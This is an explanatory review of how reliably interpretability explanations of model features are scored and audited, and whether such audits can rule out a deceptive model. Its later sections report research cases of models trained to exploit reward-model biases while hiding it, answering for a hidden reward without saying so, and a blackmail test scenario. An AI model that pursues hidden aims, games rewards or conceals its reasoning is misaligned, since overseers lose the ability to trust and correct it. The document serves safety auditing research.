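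In detection, the scorer reads each snippet and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, each snippet has some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether they fit the explanation. Given the explanation "words describing round or circular shapes", the scorer should accept a snippet with "circular" marked and reject one with "because" marked. An explanation that gets only the topic right can do well in detection, but fuzzing also tests whether it identifies the right words.

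Researchers often summarize these yes-or-no answers as balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active snippets accepted + share of inactive snippets rejected)

Guessing gives 0.5, and so does accepting every snippet.

### Would the same feature get the same score again?

In July 2026, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how stable these scores are. They scored features from two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the process at a time. For each change they calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC):

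ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

An ICC of 1 means that each feature gets the same score every time it is scored. An ICC near 0 means that repeated scores for one feature differ about as much as scores for different features. By the usual convention, an ICC below 0.5 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is good. Each cell below gives the figure for Pythia first, then the figure for Apertus.

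| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Some of the effect of changing the text collection may be real, since a feature can behave differently in prose and in computer code. But every score also became unreliable with a new random draw from the same collection, which should hardly matter. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 59% of the variation in scores, while the design of the SAE accounted for less than 7%. On both models and every measure, the choices in the table together affected scores more than SAE design did, so a small difference in scores between two published designs may come from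 the scoring process.

Average scores were much steadier. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. But the ten highest-scoring features on one draw often overlapped with those on another no more than chance would predict. A single score is therefore a poor reason to accept a particular explanation without human review.

Averaging scores from several draws would help. The average of k scores has a reliability of k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC), by the standard formula for repeated measurements, so detection on Pythia would need about 14 draws to reach 0.75. Averaging would never raise simulation's reliability to 0.75, because its ICC is around zero. These figures are only a rough guide to other set-ups, since van der Ben and colleagues used one scorer, one layer per model and fewer than 300 features per test.

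### High scores without reading the explanation

A stable score could still measure the wrong thing. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) checked whether a simple rule could score well without seeing the explanation. The main test used stored fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features with their explanations and scores.

In an active snippet, the site's software marks each token on which the feature reaches at least 30% of its peak. In an inactive snippet, it marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number of active tokens in the active snippets, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens, so inactive snippets have more marks on average (3.6 compared with 1.9). A rule can therefore reject every snippet that has exactly the fixed number of marks and accept the rest.

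On 1,001 stored tests of 500 GPT-2 features, this rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the AI scorers, which did read the explanations. The rule had an advantage because Chen supplied the fixed number. A version that used only the unlabeled marks reached 0.902 on 500 new features, while the AI scorers reached 0.844. On a small set of features from another model, Gemma 2, it was unclear which did better.

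Simulation tests have similar shortcuts. In 91% of Neuronpedia's active snippets for these features, activation peaks on the ninth of 17 tokens, and always predicting activity there gives an average correlation of 0.73. OpenAI's files for GPT-2 XL list the five most active texts first. Predicting activity throughout those five texts and nowhere else gives a correlation of 0.23, while GPT-4's simulations from the explanations averaged 0.16.

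The AI scorers may not have used these shortcuts. When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests so that the marks no longer revealed the answers, one stored scorer's balanced accuracy changed by only 0.001. Chen also stresses that the results do not show that published rankings of features or dictionaries are wrong. In a separate test, one scorer ranked 49 features similarly on snippets with and without a position cue (a rank correlation of 0.73). This is weak reassurance, because the same test failed to detect an artificial cue that Chen planted.

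A high score alone does not show that an explanation is good. A scorer can reach a balanced accuracy of 0.84 when a rule that ignores the explanation gets 0.97 on the same snippets. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule's result beside every score. Shuffling the explanations between features is another useful check. On texts cut at random positions, one scorer's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real activations when it was given the right explanations and 0.01 when it was given shuffled ones, so it was clearly using the explanations.

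### Correcting the scores with a human sample

Suppose 1% of a million explanations are wrong, and a scorer flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. It then flags 8,000 wrong explanations and 99,000 correct ones. An auditor who reported the share of explanations flagged as the error rate would report 10.7%, more than ten times the true figure. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the direction of this bias depends on the true error rate. An imperfect AI judge overstates a very low error rate and understates a very high one.

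Prediction-powered inference removes the bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, explain how it works. The scorer grades everything, people review a random sample, and the sample shows how far off the scores are:

estimated error rate = flag rate in the frame + (error rate in the sample − flag rate in the sample)

If the human sample is random, the scorer's bias affects both flag rates equally on average and cancels out, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the scorer is.

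It can still be very imprecise. In this example, its variance is about nine times that of the human sample alone, because the scorer's many false alarms add noise. The remedy is to give the scores a weight, λ:

estimated error rate = error rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate in the frame − flag rate in the sample)

When the frame is much larger than the sample, the best λ is the difference between the error rates of flagged and unflagged explanations. Here 7.5% of the flagged explanations are wrong and 0.2% of the others, so λ is about 0.07. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 explanations, 120 of them flagged, and find that 12 are wrong. The scorer flagged 12% of the sample but 10.7% of the frame, so the sample probably contains slightly too many wrong explanations. The correction lowers the estimated error rate from 1.2% to 1.1%.

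With the best weight, the variance falls by a factor of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the scorer's flag and the reviewer's verdict. If p is the error rate, s the share of wrong explanations that the scorer flags and r the overall flag rate, then

ρ² = p(s − r)² / ((1 − p) × r(1 − r))

For this scorer, ρ² is 0.051, so about 950 reviews with the scores are as good as 1,000 without them.

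False alarms are the main reason the saving is so small. Even if the scorer caught every wrong explanation, ρ² would rise only to 0.08. If it still caught 80% of wrong explanations, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.5% to save half the reviews.

Combining several scorers would help if they made independent mistakes. With three such scorers, flagging whatever at least two of them reject would raise ρ² to about 0.21. But AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, 2026) gave 32 models questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. They found that the models' errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth only about two independent votes.

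Unreliable scores limit the saving too. If the variation between random draws is mostly noise, ρ² can't exceed the ICC. A single detection score would then save at most 18% of reviews on Pythia and 7% on Apertus, even if the underlying quality it measures matched the human verdicts perfectly.

The auditor also has to estimate λ from the sample. A sample of 1,000 contains only about ten mistakes, and the added uncertainty could easily cancel a 5% gain. If reviewers find no mistakes, the estimated λ is zero and the scores don't affect the result, so the correction can't tighten the bound of about 1% that comes from 300 reviews that found no mistakes.

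The human-reviewed sample has to come from the set of explanations being audited. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can give a biased result if the reviewed items come from a different source, such as another dictionary. They prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction, which adjusts for the scorer's error rates and still works with a different source as long as those rates stay the same. However, this method needs far more human labels when wrong explanations are rare, so it is better to draw a new sample from the set being audited.

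### Using scores to choose what people read

The same flags save many more reviews if the auditor uses them to divide the frame into flagged and unflagged strata. Neyman allocation, which gives more reviews to strata whose verdicts vary more, would put 40% of the reviews in the flagged 10.7% of the frame. This halves the variance of the estimated error rate.

For a scorer that flags a share s of the wrong explanations and a share f of the correct ones, ideal allocation multiplies the variance by

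(√(s × f) + √((1 − s) × (1 − f)))²

With s = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the result is exactly 0.5. The error rate doesn't appear in the formula, so the ideal saving is the same for rare and common mistakes. The saving from correcting an ordinary sample shrinks as mistakes become rarer:

| Share of explanations wrong | Reviews saved by correction | Reviews saved by ideal allocation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 50% |
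| 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 1% | 5% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 50% |

The methods differ because most reviews in a simple random sample go to unflagged explanations, nearly all of which are correct. Correction adjusts the result only after those reviews are done, so it can't redirect them to flagged explanations.

Estimating a 1% error rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,520 reviews with a simple random sample, 1,440 with correction and 760 with ideal allocation. About 300 of the 760 reviewed explanations are flagged, and these contain about 23 mistakes. The other 460 contain about one mistake on average, and each one reviewers find raises the estimate by 0.2 percentage points. The auditor should therefore use exact bounds for the unflagged group instead of the usual margin of error.

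A poor guess at the two groups' error rates will make the saving smaller but won't bias the estimate.

Flags are even more useful for finding mistakes than for counting them. Reading all 107,000 flagged explanations would take one person a little over four years and uncover about 8,000 of the 10,000 wrong ones. If ten of the wrong explanations were dangerous and the scorer flagged them as often as the other wrong ones, reviewers would see about eight of them. A random sample of the same size would include about one. But a scorer that is given the same kind of examples as the explainer will probably miss errors that those examples don't reveal.

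An auditor who trusts the scorer can save far more reviews. Suppose the auditor assumes that the scorer flags at least 80% of wrong explanations, and has reviewers read only flagged ones. If 1% of the whole frame were wrong, at least 7.5% of the flagged explanations would be wrong, so 39 clean reviews would rule out that rate with 95% confidence. A simple random sample would need 299. But if the scorer flags only 20% of wrong explanations, a frame with a 1% error rate would pass this test 48% of the time. The guarantee is only as strong as the evidence for the 80% figure, and reviewers can't check that figure by reading only flagged explanations.

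### "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data"

Dorner and colleagues consider reviewers who give right-or-wrong verdicts on a random sample in which every item has the same chance of selection. They prove that no unbiased estimate can be more precise than prediction-powered inference with the best weight. Automated scores can therefore increase the effective size of a human sample by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the scores and the human verdicts.

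They then prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 if

0.5 ≤ agreement between scorer and reviewers ≤ share of items that are correct

Under that condition, scores help at most as much as doubling the human sample would, however many items the scorer grades. The scorer in the example agrees with reviewers on 89.9% of explanations, and 99% of the explanations are correct, so the limit applies. It would apply even to a scorer that flagged all 10,000 wrong explanations in the million and only 10,000 correct ones. That scorer would agree with reviewers 99% of the time and have a ρ² of 0.495.

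The more accurate the explainer, the harder it is for a scorer to more than double the effective sample size. If the scorer makes half as many mistakes as the explainer, the maximum effective sample size rises from two to four times the human sample. An ordinary scorer can also beat the factor of two when a large share of the output is wrong. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' test, 36% of NLA claims about themes were wrong. A scorer that judged 90% of both true and false claims correctly would reduce the number of human reviews needed in that test by about 62%.

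High agreement between an automated scorer and human reviewers doesn't guarantee that fewer human reviews are needed. If 1% of explanations are wrong and a scorer flags a random 1%, it agrees with reviewers about 98% of the time and even gets the overall error rate right, but its flags don't indicate which explanations are wrong. A published agreement rate therefore isn't enough to plan an audit, because the auditor also needs to know how often the scorer catches wrong explanations and how often it rejects correct ones.

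Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible gain on real benchmarks, using models from 2024. The gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Graded scores did somewhat better than yes-or-no judgments, but the researchers prove a similar limit for prediction-powered inference with graded scores.

The theorem does not cover samples that favor flagged items. If 1% of explanations are wrong, and a scorer flags 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones, using its scores to correct the estimate would save only 13% of reviews. Dividing reviews ideally between flagged and unflagged items would save 73%, which is better than a factor of two. The limit also matters less when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Checking an explanation against a feature's activations may well be easier than writing one, but agreeing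 with reviewers more than 99% of the time is still a very high standard.

### An experiment with 56 pairs of models

Choi and colleagues tested AI judges on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Each of eight models judged the answers of the other seven, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model on each of two benchmarks. For every pair, they calculated whether human labels were better used to check answers directly or to measure the judge's error rates for a Rogan-Gladen correction.

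Using the judge reduced the number of labels needed for only six of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, and for none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. The largest reduction was about 31%, when GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have taken four times as many labels as checking the answers directly.

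Even these figures make the judges look more useful than they are, because the calculation uses unlimited free judgments and the best possible mix of right and wrong answers for measuring the judge's errors. Finding enough wrong answers for that mix takes extra reviews. When Choi and colleagues included the price of the judgments, two of the six pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than about $4 for one pair and $22 for the other.

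The result reflects this correction more than AI judges in general. For the scorer with 80% sensitivity and 10% false alarms, Choi and colleagues' formula requires about 19 times as many labels as direct review when 1% of explanations are wrong. With the same scorer, prediction-powered inference requires 5% fewer labels than direct review. As with human reviewers, most of the labels needed for the Rogan-Gladen correction go toward measuring the false alarm rate precisely enough. With prediction-powered inference, an auditor can give a weak scorer almost no weight and lose very little.

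### Methods that do report savings

A planning method from May 2026 shows when larger savings are realistic. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts with n*, the number of reviews an evaluator would need without any scores. If an AI judge rates N items and people review a random share π of them, the design is equally precise when

1/n* = (1/N) × (1 + (1 − ρ²) × (1 − π)/π)

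In Kim's example, n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7. Having the judge rate 2,000 items reduces the number of human reviews to 65. Each additional rating helps less, and the number of reviews never falls below n* × (1 − ρ²), which is 60 here. With the ρ² of 0.05 from the rare-error example, the minimum is 190 of the original 200.

A ρ² of 0.7 is plausible when good and bad output are both common. If only 1% of explanations are wrong, a scorer that catches 80% of the wrong ones would reach 0.7 only with a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. Kim also warns that a pilot study can overestimate ρ² and leave the evaluator with too few reviews, and suggests planning with a deliberately low estimate of ρ².

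Kim finds that reviewing more items where the judge is less reliable saves at most 12.9% in the cases tested, assuming that human verdicts vary equally in every group. Ideal allocation saves much more in the rare-error example because the scorer's flags separate a group with 7.5% mistakes from one with almost none, so verdicts vary more in the first group.

In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (November 2026), Gao, Hu and colleagues describe a method that adjusts which items humans review as the audit proceeds. AI judges rate every item as it arrives. The system uses earlier human labels to predict how uncertain the human verdict is, and gives uncertain items a higher chance of review. Every item has some chance of review, and the system weights the human labels to correct for the uneven selection, as importance sampling does.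 The auditor can stop at any time without invalidating the results.

On human preferences between chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 labels for an interval 10 percentage points wide. That was 21% fewer than the best competing method, which also used AI judges and needed about 1,100. On artificial data, the method needed between 16% and 45% fewer labels than four other methods. The intervals also kept their stated confidence when the researchers made the judges biased or had them all fail on the same items, because the guarantee comes from choosing the items to review at random.

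Gao and colleagues also tested simpler ways to choose items for human review. Choosing items on which the AI judges were undecided worked no better than choosing uniformly at random, and choosing items on which they disagreed was markedly worse. Disagreement between AI judges is evidently a poor guide to how uncertain the human verdict is, so an auditor should use past reviews to learn where mistakes occur.

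These results don't show a similar saving when errors are rare. In the artificial data, half of the human labels were positive, so the system had many examples of both labels to learn from. If 1% of explanations were wrong, the first 1,000 reviews would contain only about ten mistakes. A mistake the system didn't predict would also carry a very large weight. If the explanation had a one in 100 chance of being reviewed, finding it wrong would count as 100 mistakes.

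## What does a low error rate say about the model's goals?

A low error rate among the explanations is weak evidence that a model has no hidden aim. Suppose reviewers check 2,995 of a million feature explanations and find no mistakes, and someone then searches all million for signs of deception and finds none. Concluding that the model isn't deceptive still requires several assumptions. The features that matter must be on the list and have correct explanations. Reviewers must be able to recognize a false claim about what the model believes. And explanations that fit ordinary text must still fit in unusual situations.

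### From most explanations to the ones that matter

The clean sample gives an upper bound of 0.1%, so as many as 1,000 of the million explanations could be wrong. A single deceptive feature with a harmless description would make the claim "no component serves deception" false, and a random sample would probably miss that feature.

If ten features serve a hidden aim, one correct explanation among the ten could be enough to raise suspicion. If each explanation had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, all ten would be wrong about once in ten trillion cases. But the ten features are probably active in the same rare situations, so an explainer that gets one wrong will probably get the others wrong too. If there is a 5% chance that the explainer fails completely on that kind of situation, the chance that all ten explanations are wrong is at least 5%.

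Correct explanations can also fail to reveal an aim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had given a hidden aim. Its training documents described an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the AI systems that grade a model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. When AI agents audited the model with an SAE, they found features for individual biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. A reviewer would be right to accept "chocolate in recipes" as an explanation of that feature.

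*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) suggests a general reason for such failures. Some concepts may be spread over a group of features that make sense only together. Someone who inspects the features one at a time can then miss their shared meaning or infer one that isn't there.

### What the list leaves out

A random sample supports claims only about the set it was drawn from. If a sparse autoencoder has no feature for a concept, there is no explanation of that concept to check, so the omission doesn't raise the error rate.

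For NLAs, researchers can measure how much of the activation is missing from the reconstruction. The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.6 to 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variation was missing. Much of that variation could be unimportant, and a small part of it could matter a great deal, so the percentage doesn't measure the share of concepts that are missing. If a signal of deception made up 0.1% of the variation, losing it completely would lower an NLA's FVE by only 0.001.

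An NLA also reads just one layer. In the model with the hidden aim, an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle mentioned reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often named specific biases but never the idea behind them.

SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction on average, so a concept that appears once in a million tokens hardly affects the result. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats this lack of coverage as a separate cause of failure. Klotz and Dantas found that an SAE learned no feature for purple underparts from bird photographs in which very few birds had them. The same problem appeared in earlier work on the model with the hidden aim, where auditing agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the documents about the invented study but failed with one trained without them. Ordinary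 text contains many stories about deception, but perhaps no case of this particular model deceiving its own user.

The model may still represent a concept that the SAE lacks. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compares ways of recognizing the categories in a small image collection. A simple classifier using the original activations reached an F1 of 0.998, while the best combinations of SAE features reached 0.897 for one type of SAE and 0.752 for another. The gap is large, although the comparison isn't quite fair because the classifier had more help from labels.

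*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found a similar gap for NLAs. Denamganaï gave two fairly small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is D. If a model chose D only when it saw the hint, the hint had caused the answer. In the control cases, the hint matched the answer the model would have given anyway.

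A simple classifier using the activation could partly tell these cases apart. Given one case of each kind from the MMLU benchmark, it ranked them correctly 73% of the time for Qwen and 87% for Gemma. Yet none of the 465 NLA explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. A reviewer looking only for false statements could pass all of them. Denamganaï read the explanations at a single token position, so the hint might appear in explanations of other tokens.

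### Claims that reviewers can't grade

Reviewers have no ground truth for checking a claim such as "the model believes this is a test". If a fifth of the claims in the sampling frame are of this kind, all of them could be wrong, so an upper bound of 1% on the error rate for the rest still allows an overall error rate of almost 21%.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't observe whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test, so they looked for indirect evidence by making it more or less likely to suspect one. If the NLA explanations track suspicion, the share of transcripts flagged for it should rise and fall to match.

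| Change | Expected share flagged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests instead of real use | Higher | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, compared with 4% for real coding sessions |
| Pushing the model towards suspicion | Higher | Higher on all six tests |
| Pushing the model away from suspicion | Lower | Lower on all six tests |
| More realistic prompts | Lower | Lower or the same on all eleven tests |

On seven of the ten tests in the first row, the model never mentioned a test in its output. The researchers pushed the model by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to its activations. They found the direction by comparing activations on a prompt saying the model was being tested with activations on a matched prompt. For the last row, Claude rewrote the test questions. For example, it turned an exam question about identifying a chemical into a message from someone who had just made a compound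 in the lab and wanted to know what it was. Several of the differences in this row were small enough to be due to chance.

Together, these results are good evidence that the NLA measure moves in the right direction. But a reading of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks there is a 20% chance it is being tested, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress. The percentage depends partly on how many explanations they checked per transcript, which is an arbitrary choice. They checked 50 and flagged the transcript if any of them suggested suspicion. If each explanation independently had a 0.45% chance of doing so, they would flag 20% of transcripts. With the same model beliefs, they would flag 4% if they checked ten explanations per transcript and 59% if they checked 200.

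A low reading can also be wrong. In one test, the model learns that an engineer who is about to retire it is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. The model openly mentioned a test in more transcripts than the NLA measure flagged. The 50 random tokens rarely fell in the short passage that mentioned the test, and even the explanations of neighboring tokens contained no sign of suspicion.

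### Critiques from October 2026

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* questions whether the internal state behind these results is a belief. A state that tracks benchmark formatting, or how artificial a prompt seems, would respond the same way to all three manipulations. This objection is strongest for the comparison with real use and the rewritten prompts, where the formatting changed too. It is weaker for steering because the steering direction came from a prompt that explicitly mentioned testing, though that direction could represent several related ideas. A better experiment would keep the format fixed and change only what the model has reason to believe.

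The paper also argues that training does not reward an NLA for describing a state's purpose correctly. Suppose an explanation reads "active on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'; the model is deciding to soften bad news". The reconstructor may need only the first half to find the right activation. If the second half instead claimed that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the reconstruction might be just as good.

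Denamganaï proves a more general version of this point. If the verbalizer swapped the words "honest" and "deceptive" everywhere and the reconstructor swapped them back, every reconstruction score would stay the same, but a human reader would learn the opposite of the truth. So no reconstruction score can guarantee that people will understand the explanations correctly. The proof doesn't imply that real NLAs use such a code, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French barely harmed reconstruction.

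In practice, the explanations helped readers much less than the reconstruction scores might suggest. Denamganaï gave an AI judge a true description of a conversation alongside up to eight false ones that each changed one or two claims. The score was

gain = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where accuracy is the share of false descriptions ranked below the true one, and the baseline is the judge's accuracy when it reads an explanation from a different conversation. The gain was 12% with Qwen's NLA explanations and about 25% with Gemma's. With the conversation itself, it was 92% to 100%. The judge was much better at using an explanation to pick out the right conversation, so the explanations carried the general subject but few of the details that separate a true account from a similar false one.

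Auditors can grade some claims about a model's processing. In the hint experiment, rerunning the model without the hint showed whether the hint had caused the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* proposes testing a sample of claims about what a state does by changing the state and seeing whether the model's behavior changes as the explanation implies. An auditor could then count failed predictions as errors. But a claim such as "the model intends to deceive its developers once it has more power" may not predict anything that anyone can test today. The paper points out that there are no independent checks for the hidden aims that NLAs are supposed to catch.

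### Unusual inputs and later versions

Most of the evidence about explanations comes from ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured false claims on such text, which also made up about 95% of the training text for their Claude NLAs. Their readings of suspicion came from conversations and long tasks, where the error rate could differ. Similarly, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* warns that SAE training doesn't guarantee how features behave on unfamiliar data, where a feature may respond to only part of a concept.

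Further training of the model could also make old explanations wrong, but the evidence on NLAs is fairly encouraging. Torrielli and colleagues applied existing NLAs to twelve models that had received extra training to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. The explanations named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions, even though the NLAs had not been trained on these versions of the models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw NLAs transfer well between versions of Claude, but didn't study this carefully.

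Neither result gives an error rate for the changed models. The secret-word training also adjusted only a small set of added weights. A model whose whole task is to hint at "moon" probably represents that word far more often than a deceptive model represents its aim.

Changes to the NLA matter too. Bazzani and Mossing tested NLAs on auditing tasks such as catching a silent fabrication and noticing that a hint had misled a model. Performance on every task improved early in the NLA's training, but longer training made some results worse. An auditor should therefore treat each version of the model or the NLA as a new frame. Each new frame needs another 299 clean reviews to rule out a 1% error rate, and reviewers should judge the explanations on texts that resemble the model's real work, including attempts to provoke bad behavior.

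### Can interpretability rule out deception?

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current lines of research won't produce highly reliable ways to check whether superintelligent systems are safe. By "highly reliable" he meant something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, which he had once believed interpretability could achieve. He was responding partly to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who suggested that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically instead of discovering them one by one.

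Nanda replied that interpretability has problems as deep as those of behavioral tests. Its tools have built-in errors, and researchers who find no sign of deception can't prove they didn't miss it. He still considers the work valuable because its mistakes differ from those of other methods. If behavioral tests miss 20% of deceptive models and an interpretability search independently misses half, only 10% escape both. If both methods miss the same models, the search adds much less.

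In the later *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda similarly says he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a system isn't deceptive, and he doesn't expect anything else to do so either. He explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that by December of that year his team had stopped pursuing complete understanding in favor of work it could test on concrete safety tasks.

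Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the more ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that behavior alone may not reveal whether a model is scheming (pursuing a hidden aim while appearing cooperative), and that understanding the mechanism can make this much easier to settle. As evidence of progress, he notes that a 2022 explanation of one simple behavior involved more than two dozen large parts of a model, while recent explanations of similarly complex behavior need only about half a dozen small parts. However, the recent explanations come from models his team built to be easier to understand.

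Gao also proposes a much stricter test than a spot-check. Researchers would replace a model's activations with ones predicted from the explanations alone, then measure whether the model still works as well. This would test all the explanations together and penalize anything they leave out. It could still miss a mechanism that the model uses once in a million tokens, since losing it would hardly affect average performance. Gao reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest such tests, and he admits that full understanding "might not even be possible".

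Even near-complete understanding of a model might not be enough. In the discussion below *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one commenter suggests that anyone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. Nobody would then have to prove that the missing 0.1% was harmless. Another commenter objects that the exact strengths of SAE features could carry unnoticed information, and that many parts that make sense individually could combine in unexpected ways.

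The evidence supports Nanda's view of today's methods. Barez and colleagues also consider it unclear whether current methods are sufficient for the failures that behavioral tests handle badly. Gao mainly argues about what research could achieve, and his position conflicts with Nanda's less than it seems to, because Nanda's forecast covers only research by humans. Nanda says he can't predict what large numbers of advanced AI researchers might do, and mentions that they might inspect every SAE feature in detail.

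### Leads that researchers can test

Explanations are much more useful for finding something than for showing that nothing is there, because researchers can test what they find. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA explanations suggested that the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker long before it answered. The researchers guessed that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data. The explanations also contained false details, but these did not affect the conclusion because the evidence came from the training data.

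Steering can also test a lead. In another experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the NLA explanation to say that even numbers would bring a penalty, converted the edit into a steering direction and added it to the model's activations. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random direction did. The result is good evidence that the state described in the original explanation influences the answer, whether or not it should be called a "belief".

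A low error rate reduces the number of false leads, but the error rate among the results of a particular search can be far higher than the overall rate. Suppose 5% of a million explanations are wrong, and one in 1,000 of the wrong ones falsely mentions deception. A search for deception would then return 50 false leads. If 20 features do concern deception and 19 of them have correct explanations, only 19 of the 69 results are real, though a team could still test all 69.

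If the search finds nothing, the strength of that evidence against a hidden aim depends on how often the same search finds hidden aims that exist. Auditors can estimate this rate by running the search on models with planted aims. If the search succeeds on all of 20 such models, chosen at random from a larger collection, its success rate on that collection is at least 86% with 95% confidence. At an 86% success rate, an auditor who began with a 10% suspicion of a hidden aim could lower it to about 1.5% after a search that finds nothing, if real aims are no harder to find than planted ones.

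Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiment is a start on such a record. Agents with an NLA identified the Haiku model's hidden aim without seeing its training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. But the experiment tested only one model with one planted aim, so it gives little idea of how often the search would succeed on other models.
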